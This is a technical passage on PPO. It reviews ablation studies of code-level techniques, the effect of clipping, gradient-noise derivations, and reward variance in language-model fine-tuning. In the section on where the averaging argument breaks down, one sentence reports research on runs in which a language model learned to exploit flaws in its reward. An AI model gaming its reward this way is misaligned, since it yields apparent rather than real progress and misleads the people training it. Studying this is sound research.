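Engstrom and colleagues had enough compute to ablate only the first four techniques on their list: value clipping, reward scaling, initialisation and annealing. They trained PPO with all 16 combinations of these on Humanoid and Walker2d. For each combination, they tried a grid of learning rates with five random seeds and kept the rate with the best average reward. For each technique, they then compared the 40 agents trained with it to the 40 trained without it.

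Reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each had a clear effect, and the highest rewards in the grid required all three. Value clipping showed no such benefit. Each combination had its own learning rate, so the three techniques were not just compensating for a poorly chosen learning rate. Each comparison also averages over the presence and absence of the other three techniques, which is more informative than removing one at a time from a finished system. However, five seeds per combination are few for tasks this noisy, and the same runs were used both to choose the learning rate and to measure the result.

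### PPO and TRPO with and without the techniques

The PPO paper presented its algorithm as an improvement on TRPO, but the two implementations differed in their code-level optimisations as well as in how they limit a step. To separate the two effects, Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO-M, which is PPO with clipping but none of these optimisations, and TRPO+, which is TRPO with them. They also trained PPO-NoClip, which has the optimisations but no clipping. The table gives mean reward with 95% confidence intervals, from at least 80 agents per estimate.

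| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3292 (3157–3426) | 2513 (2391–2632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO-M | 2735 (2602–2866) | 2142 (2008–2279) | 674 (656–695) |
| TRPO | 2791 (2709–2873) | 2043 (1948–2136) | 586 (576–596) |
| TRPO+ | 3050 (2976–3126) | 2466 (2381–2549) | 1030 (979–1083) |
| PPO-NoClip | 2867 (2701–3024) | 2371 (2316–2424) | 831 (798–869) |

Without the techniques, PPO has no consistent lead over TRPO. It is slightly behind on Walker2d and slightly ahead on the other two tasks. Subtracting the rows gives the effect of each change:

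| Change | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the techniques to PPO | +557 | +371 | +132 |
| Adding the techniques to TRPO | +259 | +423 | +444 |
| Replacing TRPO by PPO, without the techniques | −56 | +99 | +88 |
| Replacing TRPO by PPO, with the techniques | +242 | +47 | −224 |

Engstrom and colleagues summarise these differences in two metrics, "average algorithmic improvement" and "average code-level improvement". Each metric is the larger of two absolute differences rather than their average, which on Humanoid gives 224 for the algorithm and 444 for the code-level optimisations. The contrast is sharper when the signed differences are averaged. Adding the code-level optimisations then raises reward by 408 on Walker2d, 397 on Hopper and 288 on Humanoid, while replacing TRPO with PPO changes it by +93, +73 and −68.

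But the Humanoid average combines two sizeable effects of opposite sign. With the techniques on, PPO is clearly better than TRPO on Walker2d and clearly worse on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues' own intervals therefore contradict their statement that the core algorithm doesn't seem to have a significant impact once the techniques are held fixed. For someone already running PPO on Humanoid, switching to TRPO+ would have raised reward more than the techniques had.

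Some of that Humanoid gap may come from differences other than how the algorithms limit their steps. The appendix lists a GAE $\lambda$ of 0.85 for TRPO+ on this task and 0.95 for PPO, so the two estimated advantages differently. Engstrom and colleagues also searched for the best configuration of techniques for TRPO+, whereas PPO used the one from Baselines. The confidence intervals account for variation between random seeds but not for the role of chance in selecting the best configuration.

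PPO's tuned learning rate was also higher than PPO-M's, by a factor of four on Walker2d and 1.7 to 1.8 on Hopper and Humanoid. Annealing could account for much of this difference, since a rate that falls linearly to zero averages half its starting value. On the latter two tasks, the two versions may have taken steps of similar average size, with PPO's larger at the start and smaller at the end.

Tomar and colleagues made a similar comparison on six MuJoCo tasks, with five runs each and 10 million steps of training. Their enhanced versions used value clipping, reward and observation normalisation, orthogonal initialisation and annealing, and lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95. Mean reward rose on all six tasks for PPO and on five for TRPO, but the gains varied widely. On Humanoid, TRPO's mean reward rose from 449 to 4414, while PPO's rose only from 448 to 529.

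TRPO beats PPO on most of Tomar and colleagues' tasks, but the two tie on Humanoid without the techniques, and PPO's mean is slightly higher on Hopper with them, so the results don't fully support their conclusion that TRPO consistently beats PPO. Their PPO scores are also surprisingly low. With the techniques, PPO reached 1490 on Walker2d, less than half the score of Engstrom and colleagues' PPO, and on Ant it fell from near 1000 after a million steps to 59. Tomar and colleagues took PPO's settings from the original paper, whereas Engstrom and colleagues searched for good ones, which may explain part of the gap on Walker2d. The experiment confirms that such techniques can matter enormously, but also that they don't guarantee a stable PPO run. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from $\lambda$.

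### PPO without clipping

PPO-NoClip makes ten passes over each batch, like PPO, but sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{32}$, so no clipping occurs. It still learned all three tasks. It beat PPO-M, which uses clipping but none of the code-level optimisations, on Hopper and Humanoid, and matched it on Walker2d within the margin of error. Clipping is therefore not necessary for good performance on these tasks.

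Engstrom and colleagues go further and say that the unclipped version, PPO-NoClip, often matches standard PPO. It does on Humanoid, and on Hopper it is about 6% behind with overlapping intervals. On Walker2d it is 13% behind, 2867 against 3292, and the intervals are well apart. PPO-NoClip had an advantage in tuning, because they searched over configurations of the techniques for it but used the standard configuration for PPO.

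The search produced quite a different algorithm, as the settings for Walker2d show:

| Setting on Walker2d | PPO | PPO-NoClip |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.0000725 |
| Critic learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| GAE $\lambda$ | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Limit on gradient length | −1 (apparently off) | 0.1 |
| Range for clipped rewards | −10 to 10 | −30 to 30 |

On all three tasks, the runs without clipping used a much lower policy learning rate. They also limited the length of the gradient. The PPO runs apparently did not, even though this limit is one of the nine techniques. The lower $\lambda$ reduced the noise in the advantages. These differences would all make the policy's updates smaller or steadier, so they may have substituted for clipping.

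If clipping mainly allows larger steps, it matters a lot when someone trains at the usual learning rate of 0.0003 for ten epochs per batch, but little when they have enough compute to search for a lower rate. This could be tested directly by training PPO with and without clipping at a range of learning rates, with everything else fixed, and comparing how wide the workable range is. Comparing only the best-tuned scores would miss any difference in that range.

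### A study of 250,000 agents

The closest thing to such a test is part of a much larger experiment. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They grouped choices that might interact, such as those about the network. For each group, they randomly sampled its settings along with the learning rate, and kept the other settings near PPO's defaults.

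To judge an option, they took all the configurations that used it and reported the 95th percentile of their scores. This is roughly the score of the best of 20 random configurations, so an option doesn't score badly just because it needs unusual values for the other settings. Each configuration's score is its average reward over all of training, which favours agents that learn quickly.

One group of experiments compared six policy objectives on 2,000 configurations per task, with 1, 3 or 10 passes over each batch and learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003. PPO's clipped objective was the best on four tasks and among the best on HalfCheetah. The plain policy gradient and V-trace, which multiplies each sample's gradient by its importance ratio up to a cap, did worse on every task. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute this to how poorly these two objectives handle reused data, and conclude that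 keeping the policy close to the one that collected the data is crucial for learning from few samples.

This comparison of six objectives is better evidence for clipping than anything in the PPO-NoClip comparison, because all six used the same stabilisers, including observation normalisation, a small last policy layer and gradient clipping. Those techniques alone did not make up for a poor objective. However, neither of the losing objectives is PPO without clipping. The plain policy gradient has no importance ratio, so it doesn't correct for reused data. V-trace is closer to PPO without clipping. If a good action's ratio has risen to 1.46 and the cap is 1.2, V-trace still raises the action's probability, with a weight of 1.2, while PPO's gradient is zero.

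The result need not conflict with that of Engstrom and colleagues. About a fifth of the configurations used the lowest learning rate, 0.00003, which is within the range that suited PPO-NoClip. But a method that depends on small updates learns slowly, which lowers its score when reward is averaged over one or two million steps of training. Engstrom and colleagues also tuned the other settings for training without clipping. Together, the two studies suggest that clipping helps PPO learn quickly from reused data, and that careful tuning can recover much of the final reward without it.

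Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried adding KL penalties and limits to PPO's objective. These helped only on HalfCheetah, and there the exact limit made little difference. One of their explanations is that the clipped objective already restrains the policy enough.

### Which techniques hold up

For the nine techniques, the two studies agree only in part.

| Technique | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
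|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | No evidence of benefit | Harmful at every threshold |
| Reward scaling | Needed for the highest rewards | Tested normalising the critic's targets instead: crucial on two tasks, harmful on one |
| Initialisation and layer scaling | Needed for the highest rewards | Small last policy layer very helpful, most other choices unimportant |
| Learning-rate annealing | Needed for the highest rewards | Small gains on four of five tasks, 15% on Ant |
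| Reward clipping | Not tested separately | Not tested |
| Observation normalisation | Not tested separately | Crucial on four of five tasks |
| Observation clipping | Not tested separately | Little evidence of benefit |
| Tanh activations | Not tested separately | Best of the functions tried |
| Global gradient clipping | Not tested separately | Small gain |

Engstrom and colleagues switched two parts of the initialisation, orthogonal matrices and layer scaling, on and off together, so they could not tell which one helped. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied them separately in their larger study. They found that orthogonal matrices did about as well as most alternatives, but that making the initial weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. They were surprised that a setting papers rarely mention had such an effect.

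The evidence on the critic's scale is mixed. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalising the critic's targets, which has much the same purpose as reward scaling, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but hurt on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had found that reward scaling helped. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that the scale matters because it changes how fast the critic learns. They suggest that the results may disagree because they had turned value clipping off for this experiment. This is plausible because the strictness of value clipping depends on the scale of the values. If so, a technique's measured benefit can come partly from offsetting harm that another technique causes.

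Only some of the useful techniques work by making the policy's steps smaller. Annealing does, and a small last layer prevents the untrained policy from reacting strongly to its inputs. But Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a starting standard deviation of 0.5 for the actions was best on every task except Hopper. Compared with a standard deviation of 1, this quadruples the KL divergence caused by any given shift of the mean, so its benefit probably comes from gentler early actions. Observation normalisation evens out the gradient across inputs, which can help at any step size. Apart from the KL curves for PPO with and without the whole set of techniques, neither study measured how a technique changes the size of the policy's steps, so that part of the explanation is inferred from how the techniques work and how they affect reward.

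Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a detail that is not among the nine. They compared four ways of handling minibatches and got the best results by recomputing the advantages with the updated critic at the start of each pass, instead of once per batch. Outdated advantages therefore do some harm, and clipping does not update them.

### Later code and later studies

The ICLR Blog Track catalogue goes well beyond these nine techniques. Of its 37 entries, 13 apply to every task, 9 to Atari, 9 to robotics, and the rest to special kinds of networks and actions. Some are tiny details, such as the small constant Adam adds to its denominator. Baselines hard-codes this constant as 0.00001, a thousand times PyTorch's default. Huang and colleagues aimed to reproduce the official results exactly and ran no ablations of their own.

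OpenAI revised the official PPO implementation in its Baselines library several times, and the scores changed with the code. On the Atari game Breakout, the original version scored 275, a revision from October 2018 scored 114, and the final version from January 2020 scored 409. Two independent libraries that copied the details of the final version, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, both scored about 400. Copying these details was evidently enough to reproduce the result, although nobody has measured the individual effects of most of them.

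Recent papers have mostly kept the list or shortened it. *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025) omits value clipping from its PPO baseline because earlier work had found it useless or harmful, and drops annealing partly because the gain is small. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) takes its techniques from Huang and colleagues and keeps value clipping. Results reported for "PPO" can therefore come from different algorithms, even in papers published a year apart.

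A stabiliser from one algorithm also may not work in another. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning agent that learns a model of its environment, and its designers used a set of tricks to make it work across many tasks without retuning. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) added these tricks to a high-quality PPO implementation and found that they were not general improvements. PPO's own techniques had already produced very unequal gains for PPO and TRPO on Humanoid, which casts doubt on Engstrom and colleagues' description of them as largely independent of the algorithm.

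*Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO* (Mahmoud and Kaabouch, 2026) instead changes only the clipping rule and leaves the rest of PPO alone. Its main method sets the clipping bound for each sample using the probability of the action and the size of its normalised advantage. This method did best on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, while a simpler variant did best on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm. Standard PPO remained competitive on CartPole. The clipping rule can therefore affect performance even when the other techniques stay the same, but three small control tasks are too few to show how large the effect is elsewhere.

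## How a noisy gradient can still raise reward

Small, well-scaled steps stop a policy from changing too fast, but reward rises only if they also tend to point in a direction that improves it. PPO usually estimates that direction from about 2,000 actions at a time. These estimates are poor, but they can still be good enough because errors that differ from one batch to the next largely cancel over many updates.

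### How accurate the estimates are

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Ilyas and colleagues took policies from several points in PPO and TRPO training on simulated robots, approximated each "true" gradient with ten million state-action pairs, and compared it with ten estimates made from far fewer. With about 2,000 pairs per estimate, the cosine was low and sometimes zero or below. It fell as training went on and was lowest on Humanoid, the hardest task. Independent estimates from the same policy were also poorly aligned with each other, and the average cosine between whole policy steps was often close to zero on Walker2d and Humanoid.

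*Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*, the first version of the paper, described the gradient estimates as "often virtually uncorrelated with the true gradient" even while agents were improving. The 2020 revision says more cautiously that the correlation is poor. The difference matters because learning needs some positive correlation, though a weak one is enough.

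### Deriving the expected cosine

Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\hat g$ the average of $n$ independent single-sample estimates, each equal to $g$ plus a random error that averages to zero. Let $\nu$ be the expected squared length of one sample's error divided by the squared length of $g$. Averaging $n$ samples divides the error's expected squared length by $n$, and the error has no average component along $g$, so

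$$\mathbb{E}\langle \hat g,g\rangle=\|g\|^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2=\|g\|^2\Big(1+\frac{\nu}{n}\Big)$$

The cosine is the inner product divided by both lengths, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu/n}}$$

As an illustration, if $\nu$ is 200,000 and a batch has 2,000 samples, then $\nu/n$ is 100 and the expected cosine is about 0.10. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derived a more general version of the formula and tested it on Pendulum (a simple swing-up task) and HalfCheetah. They used about two million trajectories for each reference gradient, fitted the formula at a batch size of 65,536 trajectories and predicted the cosine at smaller batch sizes. The predictions were close, with a median error of 0.015 on Pendulum and 0.003 on HalfCheetah. The approximation is less reliable when the length of the batch gradient varies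 a lot, as it can with heavy-tailed gradients.

Their measurements also suggest that 200,000 is a reasonable order of magnitude. For 200-step HalfCheetah episodes, $\nu$ averaged 4,032 trajectories, or about 800,000 state-action pairs. A batch of 2,000 pairs is ten such trajectories, so its expected cosine would be about 0.05. However, Wei and colleagues gave the whole reward at the end of the episode, which probably makes the gradient noisier than in the standard task.

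A cosine of 0.10 is low but far above chance. A random direction in $d$ dimensions typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$ with any fixed direction, which is 0.013 for the 5,772 parameters of Wei and colleagues' HalfCheetah policy.

The formula also explains why independent estimates look unrelated. The expected cosine between two of them is about $1/(1+\nu/n)$, the square of each one's cosine with the true gradient. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.10 with the true gradient, the expected cosine between two of them is only about 0.01, which is hard to tell from zero on a graph.

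### Adding up many steps

If the true gradient barely turns and the errors are independent, the useful parts of successive steps add up in proportion to the number of steps, but the errors grow only with its square root. In the example, each step contains 1 unit of signal and 10 units of noise:

| Steps | Samples | Signal | Noise | Cosine of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
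| 10 | 20,000 | 10 | 32 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 0.95 |

After 1,000 steps the policy has moved almost entirely in the right direction, though no single step came close. The total movement after 100 steps is as accurate as one gradient computed from 200,000 samples. Measuring one batch at a time therefore gives too pessimistic a picture of training.

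### How large a step the noise allows

The sum also has to raise reward along the way, which limits the learning rate $\eta$. Suppose the expected reward $J$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Then for any estimate $\hat g$,

$$J(\theta+\eta\hat g)\ \ge\ J(\theta)+\eta\,\langle g,\hat g\rangle-\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\|\hat g\|^2$$

Averaging over batches and inserting the two expectations from above gives

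$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta+\eta\hat g)]-J(\theta)\ \ge\ \eta\|g\|^2-\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\|g\|^2\Big(1+\frac{\nu}{n}\Big)$$

The first term is the gain from moving along the gradient. The second is the possible loss from curvature, which noise makes larger because it lengthens the step without adding to the gain. The right-hand side is positive as long as

$$\eta<\frac{2}{\beta\,(1+\nu/n)}$$

and it is largest at half that learning rate, where it equals $\|g\|^2/\big(2\beta(1+\nu/n)\big)$. With $\nu/n=100$, both the largest safe learning rate and the best guaranteed gain are 1/101 of what they would be without noise. Reward can still fall on an individual step, since the guarantee covers only the average.

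Both quantities are proportional to the squared cosine, so the learning rate should be smaller when the gradient is noisier. Noise tends to grow relative to the gradient during training, partly because the gradient shrinks as the policy improves. This may be another reason annealing the learning rate helps PPO.

The inequality applies to plain gradient steps, but Adam's steps stay roughly the same size. For a step of fixed length $\ell$, Wei and colleagues show that the expected gain is at least $\ell\,\|g\|\,\mathbb{E}\cos(\hat g,g)-\beta\ell^2/2$. If the expected cosine is positive, this bound is positive for any sufficiently short step, but the longest safe step shrinks as the gradient or the expected cosine shrinks. Nobody knows $\beta$ for a neural network policy, so these results show that a workable step size exists but not what it is.

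The smoothness assumption looks reasonable in at least some cases. Ilyas and colleagues plotted Humanoid's reward around a policy. When they estimated the reward from few rollouts, the landscape looked jagged, and good parameters were impossible to tell from bad ones. With many more rollouts, the same landscape was fairly smooth.

### Why an inaccurate critic still helps

In the same study, the critic on Walker2d fitted its training targets well, even on held-out data, despite the 50% error already mentioned. The targets are the critic's own earlier predictions plus estimated advantages, so it can match them closely while both are wrong. At 2,000 pairs, using the critic as a baseline made gradient estimates only slightly more consistent than using no baseline, yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. A much better value function, fitted to the returns from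 500,000 pairs, made the estimates far more consistent.

A baseline doesn't need to be accurate to reduce noise. In the earlier two-action example with rewards of 11 and 10, $\nu$ is 441 without a baseline. A baseline of 5.25, half the ideal value, cuts $\nu$ to 110. In an extreme real case from Wei and colleagues, an untrained policy on a five-step version of Pendulum had a $\nu$ of about 70,000 trajectories without a baseline and 10 with the group average as the baseline.

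It is less clear why a small improvement in the gradient had such a large effect on reward in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments. One partial explanation is that the largest safe learning rate scales with the square of the cosine. If the critic raises the cosine from 0.05 to 0.10, that rate quadruples, so a learning rate that works with the critic could be too high without it. Small differences in progress also compound over hundreds of updates, because a better policy visits states from which it can learn more. Nobody has shown that these effects account for the tenfold gap, however.

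More accurate value estimates do not always improve training much. In training on mathematics problems, Wei and colleagues compared a critic that received only the model's input and partial response with one that also received the solution. By the last token, the critic without the solution explained 53% of the variation in reward, while the critic with it explained 97%. Yet the resulting models' accuracy on validation problems differed by at most 0.9 percentage points at every batch size.

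### The gradient noise scale

The ratio $\nu$ is a simple form of the gradient noise scale, which *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) introduced to predict how large a batch is worth using. Their fuller definition weights the two squared lengths by the curvature of the objective, since noise does little harm in directions where the objective is nearly straight. They found that the two definitions usually differ by a small constant factor in practice.

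From the gain per step they derived how many steps and samples training needs to reach a given performance:

$$\text{steps}=S_{\min}\Big(1+\frac{\nu}{n}\Big),\qquad \text{samples}=E_{\min}\Big(1+\frac{n}{\nu}\Big)$$

Here $S_{\min}$ is the number of steps needed with enormous batches, and $E_{\min}$ is the number of samples needed with tiny ones. In the running example, batches of 2,000 require 101 times the minimum number of steps but only 1.01 times the minimum number of samples. Batches of 200,000 would need just twice the minimum number of steps, but also twice the minimum number of samples. If samples are expensive and the learning rate suits the noise, training with a cosine of 0.10 is therefore close to the most efficient option. (PPO also reuses its samples, which this model leaves out.)

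McCandlish and colleagues tested the prediction on eight tasks, including Atari games and Dota 2, a complex multiplayer game. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. It also rose during training, which is consistent with the falling cosines that Ilyas and colleagues measured. Noise can exceed the gradient outside reinforcement learning too. *OpenGNS* (2026), a collection of noise-scale measurements, reports noise scales of up to a million tokens for GPT-style language models trained on text.

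### Random search as a comparison

Ilyas and colleagues cite Mania and colleagues (2018), among others, who found that a much cruder method, fairly simple random search, could match PPO and TRPO on many of the robot benchmarks. A basic version doesn't calculate the policy's gradient. It shifts the policy's parameters both ways along a random direction, compares the two rewards, and moves toward the better side by an amount proportional to the difference.

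For small perturbations $\delta$ drawn from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, each comparison gives the estimate $\langle g,\delta\rangle\,\delta$. The estimate averages to $g$, but its noise ratio is $d+1$ even if the rewards are measured perfectly. With 1,000 parameters and ten random directions per step, the expected cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+1001/10}$, or about 0.10. This matches the cosine in the PPO example, and it improves over many steps for the same reason.

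This makes PPO's success with poor gradient estimates less surprising, at least on these benchmarks. But random search gets worse as the number of parameters grows, because its noise ratio rises in proportion. The policy gradient's noise ratio doesn't inherently rise with the number of parameters, although its noise can grow with the number of action dimensions and the length of an episode.

### Where the argument breaks down

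Averaging removes only errors that average to zero. If the average estimate has a cosine of $c$ with the true gradient, the general formula from Wei and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{E}\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/n}}$$

and more samples can't raise the expected cosine above $c$. If $c$ is zero, the steps give no first-order improvement, and if it is negative they tend to lower reward. A cosine near zero in a single batch of 2,000 can't distinguish these cases from a small positive correlation. Ilyas and colleagues' comparison with ten million samples doesn't settle the matter either, because their "true" gradient is that of the surrogate, which already contains any systematic error in the advantages.

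In another, more worrying experiment, they moved Humanoid policies along PPO's and TRPO's update steps and measured true reward using a million state-action pairs at each point. Early in training, the surrogate and true reward rose together. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered true reward. Computing the step from far more samples fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation. A PPO step combines many updates on reused data, which adds systematic error. The plots cover only selected moments in training, so they don't show how often PPO's steps were harmful over a whole run.

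Averaging also helps less when the true gradient changes direction quickly. If it keeps its direction for only 20 steps in the example, the total reaches a cosine of only 0.41 with it before the earlier steps become outdated. How quickly the direction changes probably depends on the run. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* found that the main directions of the updates changed substantially more in runs where a model learned to exploit flaws in the reward than in clean runs.

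The third problem is that errors can be dependent. If the errors of any two steps in the example have a correlation of just 0.01, the cosine of the total can never exceed 0.71, however many steps the algorithm takes, because the shared part of the error doesn't cancel. Errors can become dependent when an algorithm reuses a batch or trains on responses from an outdated policy.

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, may have observed an example of this. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics with GRPO and measured the cosine between consecutive gradients. When the responses came from the current policy, the cosine stayed close to zero and training was stable. When they came from a policy 8, 16 or 32 updates old, the gradients became strongly correlated and training collapsed around steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively. With a delay of 16 updates, the correlation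 rose as early as step 80. Xu and colleagues interpret the near-zero cosines in stable training as a sign that the updates explore diverse directions, but independent noise would also produce near-zero cosines.

Their remedy shrinks the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one and skips updates that are too similar. It kept training stable even with long delays, which supports the idea that the correlation contributes to collapse. However, the remedy also makes some steps smaller, which could help by itself.

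### Why language models need differences in reward

Language model training adds another way to lose the signal. The policy gradient for one prompt depends on how rewards differ between responses:

$$\nabla J(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $y$ is a response to prompt $x$, $r$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. Identical rewards therefore give no gradient, even if all the answers are wrong, and the same holds for a sampled group in GRPO or RLOO, as noted earlier. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and gives eight responses. There is a 92% chance that all eight are wrong. For a problem that it solves half the time, the chance that all eight rewards are identical is under 1%.

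Rare successes also make the remaining signal noisier. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate of $p$, the gradient equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average $\nabla\log\pi$ of correct and incorrect responses. The squared noise from one response is also roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the ratio of squared noise to squared gradient, $\nu$, is roughly proportional to $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$ if the other factors stay the same. A problem with a 1% success rate then needs about 25 times as many responses as one with a 50% success rate for an equally accurate gradient.

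Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general limit for models that choose tokens through a softmax:

$$\|\nabla J(x)\|\le 6\,T\,K\,\mathrm{std}(r)^{2/3}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response and $K$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If the standard deviation of the reward falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. PPO's gradient satisfies the same bound at the start of each batch. In later updates, it can exceed the bound only by an amount that depends on how far the policy has moved.

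The experiments covered seven text-generation datasets and used the small language models GPT-2 and T5. In three datasets, the model's rewards were low and almost identical on many prompts, and reinforcement learning barely improved them. Adam did not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and can't restore the balance between prompts. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and rewarding randomness did not solve it either. A short phase of supervised training on example answers worked better, because some of the model's responses then earned different rewards. With examples for 1% of the prompts, reinforcement learning on some datasets reached 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

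The same problem can arise with a reward model, a network trained to score responses as people would. It could rank every pair of responses correctly while giving nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. In its experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model with higher variance sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did. The theory assumes exact gradients, so the slowdown occurs even without sampling noise. Reward variance is therefore distinct from gradient variance, which is the variation between gradient estimates that obscures the signal provided by differences in reward.

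### Gradient noise in language model training

Language model gradients are noisy even when rewards differ. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) explains that the gradient for a response sums contributions from thousands of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the reward. Given the text so far, each token's $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero, so the contributions behave like the steps of a random walk, and the expected squared length of their sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Wei and colleagues used this to show that $\nu$ grows at most in proportion to episode length, provided the total reward stays bounded and the true gradient doesn't shrink.

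The best measurements of overall noise come from *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, making one update per batch. They recorded the gradient's length at batch sizes from 512 to 32,768 responses. If noise dominates, that length should be inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, an exponent of −0.5. The measured exponent was −0.47 up to 8,192 responses. Between 16,384 and 32,768, the length fell by only 18%, compared with the 29% expected from pure noise.

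Applying the formula for $\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2$ to that last drop gives a noise scale of about 30,000 responses. This value also predicts an exponent of −0.46 for the smaller batches, close to the measured one. The gradient from a batch of 1,024 responses would then have a cosine of about 0.18 with the average gradient. This estimate is rough because the runs used different learning rates and so compared different policies. No single noise scale fits another model that Li and colleagues trained with PPO. The flattening above 2,048 responses implies a scale of about 1,200, while the steep fall below that size implies about 14,000.

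The learning curves agree with the GRPO estimate. After Li and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, training worked about equally well with batches of 512 to 8,192 responses, given the same total number of responses, even though the smaller batches had much noisier gradients. Batches of 16,384 needed 60% more responses to reach the same accuracy. Doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without raising the learning rate increased the number of responses needed by 67%, because the steps were smaller than the larger batch allowed.

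If the noise account is right, a critic should also help most when batches are small, and Wei and colleagues found this when training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 responses per batch, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more.

It is less clear how best to divide a fixed number of responses among prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that, for the same total and equally good baselines, one response per prompt gave a less noisy gradient than eight. GRPO can't take full advantage of this because it needs several responses per prompt to form its baseline. Li and colleagues saw little difference between 8 and 16 responses per prompt when the total stayed the same.

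Gradients for individual problems are harder to estimate. *GradAlign* (2026) selects training problems whose gradients point in a similar direction to the gradient on a validation set. The study computed these similarity scores twice, from fresh responses, to check their reliability. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Many training runs sample 8 or 16 responses per prompt, so the gradient from one such group is probably a poor guide to what the model could learn from that problem.

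Some measures of signal quality can also overstate the signal. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) defines a signal-to-noise ratio for each prompt by averaging the gradients of eight responses and dividing the squared length of the average by the variance between responses. Because random errors don't fully cancel in an average of eight, this ratio would be about 1/8 even if the gradients were independent and contained no signal. Only the excess over 1/8 is evidence of a signal.

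Grading errors also add noise, but they need not change the gradient's average direction. If a program that checks answers gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, the expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and the average gradient before normalisation shrinks by the same factor. Learning should then be slower but continue in the same direction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with this, finding that noise mainly affects the speed of learning as long as the verdicts remain informative. The calculation doesn't hold when the errors favour particular kinds of wrong answer, because the average gradient then points partly toward those answers.

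## Why gradient ascent tolerates a biased direction

Averaging over many batches removes the random error in PPO's gradient but not the systematic error, which is present on almost every step. Stale advantages, dropped importance ratios and clipping are main sources of this systematic error. They contribute nothing on the first step after sampling, then more as the policy changes. An imperfect critic and an ignored discount factor contribute from the start. Reward can still rise if the total error is smaller than the gradient.

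### Where the bias comes from

A game with two decisions shows how the bias arises. The player first chooses whether to continue or quit, and quitting ends the game with no reward. A player who continues then picks one of two actions, one of which wins a reward of 1. The policy continues with probability $p_1$ and picks the winning action with probability $p_2$, and each probability has its own logit. The expected reward is $p_1p_2$, so the true gradient is

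$$\nabla J=\big(p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2,\;\; p_1\,p_2(1-p_2)\big)$$

Suppose PPO collects a batch when both probabilities are 0.5, and its first few updates raise $p_1$ to 0.55 and $p_2$ to 0.7. The true gradient is now (0.173, 0.116). PPO's gradient differs from it even with unlimited samples and a perfect critic:

- The advantages are stale. At sampling time, continuing was worth 0.5, the chance of winning afterwards. It is now worth 0.7, but PPO still uses 0.5, so the first component is 0.124 instead of 0.173.
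- PPO has dropped all but one importance ratio. The old policy reached the second decision 50% of the time and the new one reaches it 55% of the time. Correcting for this would take the ratio of the first action, but PPO uses only the ratio of the second. The second component is therefore 0.105 instead of 0.116.
- Clipping removes gradients. At the second decision, the winning action has a ratio of 1.4 and the losing one 0.6. With $\epsilon=0.2$, both are past the bound that applies to them, so the second component falls from 0.105 to 0.

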